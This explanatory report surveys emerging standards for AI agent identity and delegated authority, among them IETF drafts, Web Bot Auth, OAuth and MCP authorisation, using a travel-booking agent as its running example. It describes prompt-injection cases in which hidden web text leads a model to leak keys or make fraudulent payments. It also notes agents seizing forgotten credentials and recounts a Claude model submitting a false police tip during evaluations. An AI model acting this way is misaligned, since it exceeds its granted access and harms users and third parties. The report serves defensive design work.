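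An agent can also act as its user without receiving the user's password. Many developers run agents on their own computers, under their own accounts, so the agent can open any file and run any command that the developer can. The computer records all of this as the developer's activity. It is also hard for a company to keep a central list of its agents when they run on hundreds of laptops. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that people will keep working this way, and advise running the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach.

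Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake already let customers' software log in with short-lived workload credentials instead of static keys, and he takes this as evidence that the AIMS approach works in practice. But WIMSE's chairs noted in their July slides that vendors use at least two OAuth mechanisms as well as proprietary ones.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

The July version of AIMS prohibits the language model from having access to the agent's credentials or any that its tools need. Sheffer had asked for this in his review. He considers the model the part of an agent most vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. If the private key were in the model's context, an instruction hidden in a hotel's web page could cause the model to post the key somewhere public.

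The rule is practical because the surrounding program, not the model, sends the agent's requests, so only that program needs the credential. Bu also suggests putting all keys and signing behind a separate component that receives narrowly defined requests and can refuse them. In the trip example, this component could reject any payment that takes the total above $600, whatever the model has read.

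Without such a check, the rule prevents theft but not misuse. A malicious page could still cause the model to pay for a worthless booking. The program would sign the request, and the payment service would correctly verify that it came from copy 0417. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to make an invoice agent alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments.

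An agent may also get hold of credentials that nobody issued to it. A NIST publication warns that an agent pursuing a goal may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. An agent may also ask the user for her password through a feature of the Model Context Protocol that lets agents request more information. The protocol's documentation warns developers against using this feature for sensitive information.

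### Checking the code and the model

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group within OASIS, approved its paper on 20 March 2026, less than three weeks after the first version of the IETF draft. Both documents recommend giving agents identities separate from their users', issuing short-lived credentials, and using existing identity systems instead of building new ones. The Coalition asks for more evidence than the IETF draft does, and asks for more as the risk increases.

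| | Kasselman and colleagues | Coalition for Secure AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of identity | The agent, as a workload | Each running instance |
| Evidence about code and model | Optional; the organisation decides | Required for higher-assurance tasks |
| Timing of checks | When issuing or renewing a credential | Also at every critical operation |
| Keys protected by hardware | Optional | For high-risk, highly capable agents |
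| Static API keys | Antipattern | Only for legacy or low-risk, simple agents, with frequent replacement |

For higher-assurance tasks, the Coalition wants a signed manifest that lists the agent's code hash, version and signer. A verification service then checks that the running agent matches the manifest. A company can require the manifest to cover the model too. If the check fails, the company blocks the agent from high-impact actions and starts revoking its access. The Coalition is concerned that an attacker could replace an approved model while the agent keeps its credentials. Proof of possession would not reveal the replacement, because the agent would still have the correct key.

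A check on the model is most useful when the travel company runs the model itself. If the agent calls a model on another company's servers, the travel company cannot inspect the weights and must rely on the provider's statement about which version answered.

The paper is inconsistent about how long an identity should last. Its summary proposes a "short-lived, unique identity", while a later section recommends a persistent one that lasts for the agent's entire lifecycle. The two proposals are compatible if the identity lasts as long as the running instance and only the credentials are replaced, which is close to the AIMS design.

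Checking at every critical operation is also hard. Sheffer wanted the IETF document to mention the option of attaching fresh evidence about the agent's state to individual messages. At WIMSE's July meeting, Tirumal Reddy and Nathanael Ritz presented a way to carry such evidence in web requests, because evidence tied to the connection does not get past the first gateway. One participant objected that the evidence must be tied to the session and pointed to a known vulnerability, according to the IETF's minutes. Another called the combination of platform evidence and keys very complex.

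### Are agents workloads?

AIMS depends on the premise that an agent is a workload like any other. Lombardo argues that an agent needs an identifier and credentials, has to authenticate and asks for permission, and that the industry has handled all of this for ordinary services for years. He grants that the risks differ, because an agent chooses which tools to call while it is running, a single task often crosses several organisations' systems, and copies may exist for only seconds.

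A reader commenting on NIST's post objects that, because agents behave probabilistically, permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Suppose the booking agent may spend $260 on a hotel. It could have a valid identity, stay within its permission, and still book a $250 room in the wrong town for a traveller going to Lisbon.

Kasselman answers in the IETF's June minutes that engineers have to solve identity before they can reason about authorisation. This seems right but incomplete. A company that cannot tell its agents apart cannot give one a lower limit, trace the bad booking or block the copy that made it. The objection is about the layers above identity, and ordinary software with a bug can also misuse a valid permission.

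However, this unpredictability weakens one part of the identity layers, posture assessment. A company that verifies the code of a conventional payroll program learns a good deal about what the program will do. It learns much less from verifying an agent, because the same code and model can act differently after reading a different web page. Posture assessment can establish that copy 0417 is the approved booking agent, but it offers little assurance about how that agent will handle its next booking.

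Some WIMSE participants object to the definition. At the July meeting, one speaker asked whether the draft could separate agents from workloads, and another opposed the draft for conflating the two. A third doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether a program with only a client ID and a secret counts as one. Richer had asked a related question in June, about what it looks like "when your agent looks like a workload". He wanted the document to be clear about which cases it suits.

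Sheffer, who supports the draft, pointed out that it suits a company badly if the company buys or rents agents from other firms. Such a company may be unable to inspect the agents or install credentials in them, though it can do both with agents it builds and runs itself. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual draft from an engineer at Anthropic, adapts AIMS to platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform gives every agent a permanent identifier that it never reassigns, and signs a statement of that identifier. The agent exchanges the statement for an access token at the authorisation server that protects the service it is trying to use. That server has to set up trust only once, with the platform's issuer for that customer, rather than with each agent. The statement identifies the agent to the server, but the server has to rely on the platform for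 any assurance about what the agent is running.

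## Proving an agent's identity to unfamiliar websites

The booking agent looks for a room on the website of a small hotel in Lisbon. The hotel has never dealt with the travel company behind the agent and cannot inspect the agent as the company can. If the traveller has shared her login with the agent, the hotel may see only an ordinary customer. NIST considers consumer cases like this harder than those inside a company. Booth and colleagues left external agents out of NIST's first project on agent identity.

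### User-agent strings, robots.txt and internet addresses

Web requests usually carry a user-agent string, a line of text in which a program names itself, but anyone can write any name there. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent operating a browser such as Chromium may want to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

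A robots.txt file lists the parts of a website that bots (automated visitors) should leave alone, but a bot can ignore it. In *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases*, Needham and Craig (2025) estimated in July 2025 that bots made about 23% of requests to the BBC's website, although the BBC used robots.txt to try to turn bots away. They added that the true share was hard to assess because the BBC could not identify bots accurately. The file also identifies bots by their user-agent strings, which an impostor can copy. A site may therefore punish an honest bot for what an impostor did under its name, according to Nottingham (2026) in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*.

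Sites mostly enforce their rules by blocking internet addresses. This also blocks anyone else using the same address, and a bot on rented cloud servers loses its reputation whenever its address changes. An agent could instead set up a secret password with each site, but this doesn't work for an agent that may visit any site on the web.

### Signing a web request

The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working on a method that requires no prior arrangement. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its own internet domain, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. The signatures follow HTTP Message Signatures, the same standard that WIMSE adapts for use inside companies. In Meunier and Major's draft, the visit to the hotel's website would go like this:

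1. The travel company creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file, called a directory, at a fixed location on its domain, `travel.example`.
2. The agent prepares a request for the hotel's list of rooms.
3. The agent program signs the hotel's domain name and the company's own. The signature also covers the time of signing, an expiry time (ideally within 24 hours), a fingerprint of the key and the label `web-bot-auth`.
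4. The agent sends the request with three extra headers. `Signature` contains the signature, `Signature-Input` lists what it covers, and `Signature-Agent` points to `travel.example`.
5. The hotel's server fetches the directory over a secure connection, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
6. The server finds the key with the right fingerprint and checks the signature.
7. If the signature is valid, the server attributes the request to that directory and applies the hotel's own rules. It might limit the number of requests, for example, or block them all.

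The check can also fail, or it can be inconclusive, for instance because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish between these results, because an outage at the travel company is not evidence of forgery.

This scheme identifies the agent by the directory's address rather than by the key, so the hotel can still recognise the agent after the company replaces its keys. But the hotel's server has to look up the address and the key together. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on her own domain and visits the hotel once, so that the server saves the key. She then signs a second request with the same key but names `travel.example` as the source. A server that searches its saved keys by fingerprint alone will accept the signature and attribute the request to the travel company. The company cannot detect this, because the server never fetches the real directory.

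### What the hotel still does not know

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. The hotel still doesn't know who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the traveller has authorised it to book. An operator whose address has a bad reputation can also set up a new address. Meunier and Major accept this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

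The minimum signature also ties the request only to the hotel's domain, not to a particular page or to the content of the request. Until the signature expires, anyone who captures it from the agent's search could attach it to a different request to the same hotel, such as a booking. Agents can sign the page address and a digest of the content too. Meunier and Major do not require the digest, since most automated traffic only reads pages and the extra work would slow every agent down. The hotel would be wise to require both for a $260 booking.

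If someone steals the private key, the company can remove the public key from its directory, but each website keeps accepting the stolen key until its saved copy of the directory expires. In the draft's sample directory, that takes up to a day.

If all thousand copies of the booking agent shared one directory, the hotel could not single out a faulty copy. The company can publish separate directories for agents it wants sites to distinguish. Meunier and Major warn against giving individual users their own keys, because websites could then track them. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which the operator adds the agent's purpose and expected request rate. Like most of an A2A Agent Card, these are the operator's own statements.

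### Status of the draft

Meunier (2025) presented two early drafts to the IETF's HTTP group in May 2025, with a live demonstration. The IETF formed the Web Bot Auth group on 23 October 2025 and planned to have specifications ready for its steering group by April 2026 (IETF, *WG Action*, 2025). At a meeting on 4 November, several engineers asked the group to define the problem before discussing solutions, and the chairs skipped the detailed proposals (IETF minutes, 2025).

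The group missed the April date. Meunier and Major's text first appeared as a working-group draft on 1 September 2026. It is meant to become a standard but is still at version 00, which expires on 5 March 2027. Some developers have already deployed the scheme, so the draft includes instructions for handling an older form of the `Signature-Agent` header that existing deployments still send.

The group's remit is also narrower than its name suggests. Its IETF charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers AI agents that visit websites made for people. It excludes interfaces made for software, authentication of the user behind an agent, and ways to detect bots that don't sign their requests. The group's work therefore wouldn't cover the booking agent contacting a hotel chain's own agent over A2A.

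### Credentials, authenticators and card networks

With Web Bot Auth the operator vouches for itself. In other schemes someone else vouches for the agent or its user.

A verifiable credential is a signed statement that an issuer makes about someone or something. The holder stores it and presents it to anyone who needs to check it. Its subject can have a decentralised identifier (DID), which leads to a document listing the subject's public keys. The W3C has published standards for verifiable credentials and DIDs. In the trip example, a business registry could issue the travel company a credential with its legal name, and the company could issue one stating that it operates the agent. The hotel would check both signatures and ask the agent to prove that it holds the right key.

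This can give the hotel more than a domain name, and it can be combined with selective disclosure. But the hotel has to know and trust the registry. Anyone can create a DID, and by itself it only proves control of a key. Issuers and websites would also have to agree on what a credential for an agent should contain.

According to NIST, the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to issue authenticators to agents and bind them to users' identities, but this work is "still in early phases". If it succeeds, a traveller with an account at the hotel could give her agent its own way to log in instead of her password, and the hotel would see that the agent is linked to her account. The hotel would not know from the link alone what she allows the agent to do, and the link would be of little use on a site where she has no account.

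Card networks already have relationships with both banks and shops. In October 2025, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. The protocol also uses HTTP Message Signatures, but Visa approves the agents and supplies their public keys to shops, so a new developer depends on Visa's approval. The agent signs the shop's domain and page, a short validity period and a single-use value, and includes a label that distinguishes browsing from paying. The shop can then check that Visa has approved the agent and that the request is fresh and meant for this shop. Proving that the traveller approved this room at this price takes a separate signed mandate.

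| Method | Who vouches | What the hotel can verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Nobody | Nothing | Everything |
| Web Bot Auth | The agent's operator | The request comes from a holder of a key at a certain address | Who the operator is; what the user allowed |
| Verifiable credential | An issuer, such as a business registry | The issuer signed these facts about the holder | Whether the issuer is reliable |
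| FIDO agent authenticator (early work) | The user's existing account | The agent is linked to that account | The agent's limits; sites without an account |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Visa approved the agent; the request is fresh and meant for this shop | Whether the user approved the purchase |

### Amazon and Perplexity

All of these methods work only if the operator wants websites to recognise its agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser called Comet with an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon objected that the agent did not identify itself. The public dispute began in November 2025 (Campbell, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, 2026). In March 2026 a court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026).

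On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted the ban. It found Amazon unlikely to show that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court treated the user, not Perplexity, as the party visiting the site. The judges also thought a ban would reduce consumer choice and hold back a young technology, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

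Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit itself was due to continue after the August ruling, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

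Rijo concludes that no statute lets retailers and publishers bar such agents. This goes further than the court's pre-trial ruling on how likely Amazon was to win under hacking laws. Lifting the ban doesn't oblige Amazon to serve Perplexity's agent. Amazon can still try to block it by technical means, but has to recognise it first. Perplexity has little reason to sign the agent's requests, because Amazon could then block them all with one rule.

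### The false tip in Philadelphia

Identification can also matter when an agent does something its operator never intended. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken such actions on real websites. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

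If the request had carried a signature and the website had checked it, the police could have seen that the tip came from an automated system, traced it to the address of the operator's keys and asked about it the same day. But somebody would have had to look, and people rarely investigate a message in the spam folder. The signature also would not have revealed that the tip was false. It would not have helped Anthropic notice sooner either, because a company has to monitor its own agents to do that.

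### Knowing who is asking

Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that an identity layer for agents shows a website who is visiting but doesn't help it decide whether to grant access. According to the IETF's minutes, Alissa Cooper made a similar point at the Web Bot Auth meeting in November 2025. She asked whether sites care about a bot's identity or its behaviour, since identity seemed to her a poor proxy for behaviour.

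Meunier and Major concede that a signature does not settle whether to admit an agent, and they leave that decision to each site. They argue for signatures because a site can judge a bot by its past behaviour only if it can tell which requests came from the same source, and it can do this more reliably with a signature than with an internet address. For some purposes, a site doesn't need to link requests to a source. Nottingham notes that a site flooded with requests can respond to the flood without knowing who is behind it.

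The continuity argument is sound for large sites that see the same agents every day, but a small hotel in Lisbon may see the travel company's agent twice a year, too rarely to judge it. The Web Bot Auth group won't supply a shared reputation system, because its charter rules out tracking bots or assigning reputations to them. John Levine reminded the November meeting that email reputation has had three decades to develop and still isn't perfect. The hotel will probably leave the decision to the company that protects its website from attacks.

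### Who could become a gatekeeper

Such companies sit in front of many websites at once, and Meunier and Major's draft lets them check signatures on a site's behalf. If a few of them turned away unsigned or unfamiliar agents, a new developer would need their approval to reach much of the web. Nottingham reports the concern that all bots might eventually have to authenticate, which would make it harder to introduce new ones and favour established companies. At the November meeting, Daniel Gillmor feared that the work would only create a fast lane for well-resourced providers. He also said that Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products, might send a bot to check the prices an anonymous shopper sees. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it different prices.

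There are several replies. Anyone with a domain can publish a key without registering or asking permission. Meunier and Major say that a missing signature gives a site no information about the sender, and that their protocol gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. The group's charter requires it to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". Nottingham points out that the system already favours large operators, because a bot that doesn't control its own internet addresses struggles to build a reputation. Some bots also belong to companies more powerful than the sites they visit.

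These replies show that the protocol does not require gatekeepers, but gatekeepers could still emerge. Each site, or the company protecting it, can reject unsigned requests, and a reliable way to recognise approved bots makes that policy easier to adopt.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a different design in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. A bot first registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether the bot meets some policy, such as belonging to a registered company. The anchor issues a signed endorsement. At a new website, the bot uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has an endorsement from this anchor and has not already used it there in the current period. It then receives a credential for a limited number of visits. The site can therefore limit each bot's requests, but it learns only that one of the anchor's bots is visiting, so it cannot single out Consumer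 Reports.

This approach makes bots less accountable, because a site cannot keep a list of blocked bots or audit what a particular bot has done. An operator can also collect several endorsements if registration is cheap. Gatekeeping also remains a problem, because an anchor can refuse to register a bot. Rescorla and Barnes would prefer bots to need only a few credentials, which is easiest with a small number of anchors. They expect that a large network serving many websites might run its own anchor.

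Their proposal is an early individual draft that has had little security analysis, but the group gave it as much time as the signature draft at its July meeting, according to the IETF's agenda (2026). A site could use both methods. A hotel, for example, could accept an anonymous credential for a search of room prices, because it only has to keep the number of requests manageable. For a booking, an agent with a stable, public identity would be better, because the hotel needs someone to contact if the guest never arrives.

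## Giving an agent authority to act for a person

Before the booking agent can spend the traveller's money, the traveller has to give permission in a form the airline can check. Most proposals use OAuth for this. OAuth works well for a simple yes or no, but is less suited to an instruction such as "at most $600" or to a trip that involves several companies.

### Delegation and impersonation

An agent that acts by delegation uses its own identity, and the records show both the agent and the person it acts for. An agent that impersonates someone uses that person's credentials, and the records show only that person. If the agent buys the $340 flight, the airline's log might contain one of these entries:

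| Log field | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Account | traveller-8841 | traveller-8841 |
| Software | Unknown browser | Booking agent, travel.example |
| Permission | Full account access | Search and book flights |
| Action | Bought flight to Lisbon, $340 | Bought flight to Lisbon, $340 |

If the traveller later disputes the purchase, the impersonation entry doesn't help the airline find out whether she, her agent or a thief made it. With the delegation entry, the airline can trace the purchase to the travel company and block the agent without locking the traveller out of her account. Neither entry shows whether the agent did what she asked.

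An agent can impersonate a user without a password. Under OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 standard for trading one token for another, a server can issue a token that names only the user, or one that also names the agent in a field called `act` (for "actor"). *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, uses this field. Kasselman and colleagues instead use two ordinary OAuth fields, naming the user as the token's subject and the agent as its client.

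In both designs the log shows what the token contains, not who sent it. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which Flanagan compares to cash in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026). If a thief copies one and uses it to buy a ticket, the airline will record a purchase by the agent.

### How the agent gets a token

For a user who is present to approve, Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth's authorisation-code flow. With some details from the Model Context Protocol's version of it, the flow would go like this:

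1. The agent program opens the airline's login page in the traveller's browser. The link contains the agent's client ID, the permissions it is asking for, the address of the airline's booking service and a hash of a random secret that the program has just created.
2. The traveller logs in, ideally with a passkey, which a fake login page cannot capture. The authorisation server shows her which software is asking and for what, and she approves.
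3. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the agent with a short-lived authorisation code.
4. The agent program sends this code to the authorisation server, along with the random secret. It also authenticates itself with its own credential.
5. The authorisation server hashes the secret, compares the result with the hash from step 1 and returns an access token.
6. The agent sends the token with its request to buy the ticket.

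The authorisation code passes through the browser, where other software might intercept it. A technique called PKCE protects the code with a random secret, which the agent program sends directly to the authorisation server, so a stolen code is useless without the secret.

In step 4, Kasselman and colleagues want the agent to use short-lived workload credentials instead of a fixed client secret. Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, already runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

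The traveller approves only once, in step 2. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) points out that the agent may act on this approval hundreds of requests later, in ways she never pictured. OAuth can show that the permission is still valid, but not that she would still want the purchase.

### What the airline's server checks

An access token is often a signed piece of structured data. The one for the booking agent could contain:

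```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "sub": "traveller-8841",
  "client_id": "https://travel.example/booking-agent.json",
  "aud": "https://api.airline.example",
  "scope": "flights:search flights:book",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472600
}
```

The last two numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970. They give this token a lifetime of ten minutes. When the agent tries to buy the ticket, the airline's server first verifies the signature and then goes through the fields:

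| Field | Content | What the server checks |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The authorisation server | The airline trusts this issuer, whose key made the signature |
| `sub` (subject) | The traveller's account | This account may buy tickets |
| `client_id` | The booking agent | The airline has not blocked this agent |
| `aud` (audience) | The service that the token is for | It is this server |
| `scope` | What the agent may do | It includes booking |
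| `exp` (expiry) | When the token stops working | That time has not passed |

Kasselman and colleagues require the server to take both the user and the agent into account. For example, the airline might let the traveller change the name on a ticket herself but not let an agent do it. Liu and colleagues add that the subject must be the traveller's account at the airline, not her account at the travel company, so that the airline's server can immediately identify whose booking it is.

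Some tokens are random strings that the airline's server can't interpret, so it has to ask the authorisation server what they allow. This takes an extra request each time, but anyone who sees the token learns less about the traveller. Kasselman and colleagues prefer this approach where privacy matters.

The sample token would pass all these checks if the agent tried to buy a $3,400 ticket.

### "At most $600"

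A scope is a label that a token either includes or doesn't. The airline could define a scope called `book_up_to_600`, but the next traveller may have a budget of $450, so the airline would need a new scope for every amount.

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension from 2023, let the agent ask for permission with structured data instead. The request and the resulting token both have a field called `authorization_details`, which for this trip could be:

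```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "flight_purchase",
    "actions": ["book"],
    "max_amount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "600.00" }
  }
]
```

The authorisation server can show the traveller the limit when she approves, and the airline's server can compare it with the ticket price. But the extension requires only the `type` field. Each service defines its own types and their contents, so `flight_purchase` and `max_amount` are not standard names.

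Liu and colleagues use the same field for a rule written in Rego, a language for access policies. Their example allows an agent to add an item to a shopping cart if it costs $50 or less, and a rule could also depend on the time of day. The agent submits the rule, and the authorisation server checks that it is safe to run and shows the user what it would permit. The shop's server then applies the rule to every request. Their token also contains a signed record of the text that the user saw and how she confirmed it. The traveller and the airline could check this record if they later disagreed about whether she had approved $600 or $6,000.

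Neither format limits the total by itself. If the rule applies to each purchase separately, the agent can buy two $400 tickets. The airline could keep a running total, but it can't see what the agent spends at the hotel. To enforce a $600 limit for the whole trip, someone who sees all the payments, such as the travel company's payment service or the bank that issued the card, must add them up. The agent could instead ask for a $340 limit at the airline and a $260 limit at the hotel, but then the traveller relies on the agent to split the budget correctly.

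AuthZEN, an interface from the OpenID Foundation, makes it easier to apply a rule that depends on earlier purchases. It separates the server that receives a request from the service that decides on it. Before paying for the flight, the travel company's payment service could send this question to the decision service:

```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "traveller-8841" },
  "action": { "name": "pay" },
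  "resource": { "type": "trip", "id": "lisbon-3-days" },
  "context": { "agent": "booking-agent", "amount": 340, "currency": "USD" }
}
```

The decision service looks up what the agent has already spent on the trip and replies with `"decision": true` or `"decision": false`. The company can change the rules in one place without issuing new tokens. AuthZEN standardises the form of the question and the answer, but not the rules or the names of the actions, so companies still have to agree on what "pay" covers. The two methods work well together because Rich Authorization Requests can record what the traveller approved and AuthZEN can help apply it to each payment.

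Someone also has to turn the traveller's sentence into structured data. Kasselman and colleagues call the task she sets a "mission" and expect the agent to work out in a planning step which permissions it needs, but they leave the method out of their draft. If the language model does the translation, it may misread her request or follow an instruction hidden on a web page, so a clear approval screen is an important safeguard.

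### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server offers tools, such as an airline's flight search, and a client is the part of the agent program that connects to the server. The first version, from November 2024, had no authorisation framework. The protocol has had four versions since March 2025, and each has changed how agents obtain permission.

| Version | Main changes to authorisation | Problem |
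|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | No common way to grant access |
| 18 June 2025 | Servers check tokens and name the authorisation servers they trust; clients state which server a token is for | A malicious server could reuse a token elsewhere |
| 25 November 2025 | A client's ID can be a web address; clients can ask for more permissions as they go | Clients and servers that have never met; overly broad requests |
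| 28 July 2026 | Clients check which authorisation server replied; credentials stay with the server that issued them | Confusion between authorisation servers |

The Model Context Protocol (2025) added the OAuth framework in March 2025 and in June classified MCP servers as resource servers, which check tokens that an authorisation server issues. If an agent connects without a token, the MCP server refuses the request and points the agent to a file listing the right authorisation servers, so the agent's developer doesn't have to configure them in advance.

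The June version of the Model Context Protocol also required clients to name the server they want a token for. Suppose the agent uses an attacker's weather tool, and the tool and the airline trust the same login provider. If the airline's server does not check a token's audience, meaning the server the token is intended for, the attacker can take the token the agent sends with its weather query and use it at the airline. Dissanayaka calls this "audience confusion" and considers it the most common exploit in production. Under the newer rules, the token lists the weather tool as its audience, so the airline's server has to reject it.

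Servers also must not pass on a token they have received. If the airline's MCP server needs a seat map from another company, it must get its own token. Otherwise every company along the way would hold a token it could misuse.

Under OAuth, developers traditionally register an application with each authorisation server beforehand, which is impractical for an agent that may connect to any of thousands of servers. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol therefore recommended Client ID Metadata Documents. With this method, the client's ID is the address of a file describing the client, as with the `client_id` in the sample token, and the authorisation server reads the file when needed. The file shows which software is making the request. As Dissanayaka notes, it does not authenticate a particular copy, and the authorisation server still has to decide whether to accept that software.

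The same version of the Model Context Protocol let agents start with few permissions and ask for more when they need them. If the booking agent may only search but tries to book, the server rejects the request and names the missing scope. The agent then sends the traveller back to the approval page. This works only while she is available to respond, and Dissanayaka worries that people will approve such requests by reflex.

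The July 2026 version deals mainly with agents that use many authorisation servers at once, one of which may be hostile. In a mix-up attack, the hostile server tricks the agent into believing that the server issued an authorisation code that came from the airline. The agent then tries to redeem the code by sending it to the attacker. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) has the agent record which authorisation server it expects before it opens the browser, then compare this with the issuer named in the reply. If they differ by even one character, the agent must reject the reply. Authorisation servers "should" include their name but don't have to. If a server omits its name and hasn't announced that it will include it, the agent continues without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later version.

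According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the maintainers also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, an older method in which a client registers itself automatically. Authorisation servers had to store a record for every agent that registered this way. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements in this version and finds that they all apply practices OAuth engineers have known for years. The refinements include guidance on refresh tokens, which let an agent obtain new access tokens after the user has left.

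Authorisation remains optional in the Model Context Protocol, and servers that run on the user's own computer are supposed to take credentials from their environment instead. The authorisation rules also assume "a person with a browser at consent time", according to the protocol's November 2026 roadmap. Agents that work while the user is away often rely on pasted API keys or long-lived refresh tokens. The maintainers want to give these agents a standard way to use either their own identity or one that a user has delegated to them. They also want to tie each token to its holder's cryptographic key so that thieves cannot use stolen tokens. They have moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027.

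### Access across companies

Each company that runs its own authorisation server normally asks the user for approval separately. If the agent needs the traveller's calendar, her employer's expense system and the airline's business portal for a work trip to Lisbon, she would have to log in and approve access three times.

With identity chaining, an authorisation server in one organisation vouches for the user and the agent to an authorisation server in another. The agent exchanges its current token for a signed grant addressed to the second server, then exchanges that grant for an access token from that server. This works only if the second organisation already trusts the first.

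Inside companies this trust often exists, because employees log in to many outside services through one identity provider, such as Okta. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2025), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, build on it. In their design, access to the airline's portal would work like this:

1. The traveller logs in through her employer's identity provider, and the agent receives proof of her login.
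2. The agent asks the identity provider for a grant addressed to the airline's authorisation server.
3. The identity provider checks whether the employer allows this agent to use the portal for this employee. If so, it signs the grant.
4. The airline's authorisation server verifies the signature and issues its own access token, with its own limits.
5. The agent presents the token to the portal.

The traveller never sees an approval page from the airline because her employer has already decided for her. The employer gains central control and a single record of who has access to what, and she cannot connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. However, she no longer decides which agents can reach which of her work accounts.

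The Model Context Protocol has adopted this design as an optional extension, which Carleton announced as stable in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (June 2026). Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic added it to Claude, and Asana, Figma, Linear and others accept it on their servers. Atlassian describes its support as a private beta. The extension relies on a grant that is not yet a finished standard, since Liu and colleagues still cited it as an Internet-Draft in July 2026.

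In Anthropic's implementation, according to its documentation, the signed statement about the user can come from the customer's identity provider or from Claude. If it comes from Claude, the receiving service has to trust an AI company to identify the customer's employees correctly.

None of this helps much with a private holiday. The airline and the small hotel in Lisbon share no identity provider that could decide for the traveller, and the hotel has no reason to trust the airline's authorisation server. She must approve each of them separately, or let the travel company make both bookings under its own contracts.

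### An agent acting on its own account

Some agents act for no particular person. The travel company might have its agent collect fares every night to plan special offers. OAuth provides the client credentials grant for such cases. The agent authenticates itself and receives a token for its own permissions. No user logs in, and the token's subject is the agent.

An agent with its own permissions can let users get around the limits on theirs. Suppose the company's agent may read all customers' bookings, and a traveller asks it who else is flying to Lisbon on Friday. If the agent uses its own token to answer, she gets information she could not have requested herself. Whenever the agent works for her, it should use a token she has delegated to it.

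The *Workload Authorization Grant* draft addresses platforms where employees create agents as needed, such as one for each chat channel or code repository. The person who creates an agent usually has no authority to set up credentials for it at other companies. Carleton writes that, as a result, all the agents end up sharing one credential.

Under the draft, once an outside service trusts the platform, each agent can present its own statement signed by the platform. The statement contains the agent's identifier and properties such as its name, groups and roles. In the August version's example, a "Support Triage Agent" has the role "responder", works in a certain chat channel and holds a statement that is valid for five minutes. The service must not reject an agent just because the agent is new to it. The service decides by its own rules what a "responder" may do.

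This removes a step for every new agent, but it makes the platform's controls more important. If any employee can create an agent with the role "responder", any employee can get that role's access. The statement is also a bearer credential, and the August version does not specify how an agent should prove that the statement belongs to it.

Paul Carleton of Anthropic was the sole author of that version. His co-authors on the version of 2 November 2026 work at OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity. The draft says that it is exploratory and does not represent the employers' positions, so it isn't an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI. It excludes agents that act for a user, but is intended to work alongside methods that cover them.

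### Two founding texts

South, Marro and colleagues proposed much of this approach in January 2025, two months before the Model Context Protocol had any authorisation. Their paper, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extends OAuth and OpenID Connect with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and a third, the delegation token, connects the two and sets out what the agent may do. A service could check all three before accepting a request. They also wanted to translate instructions in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit.

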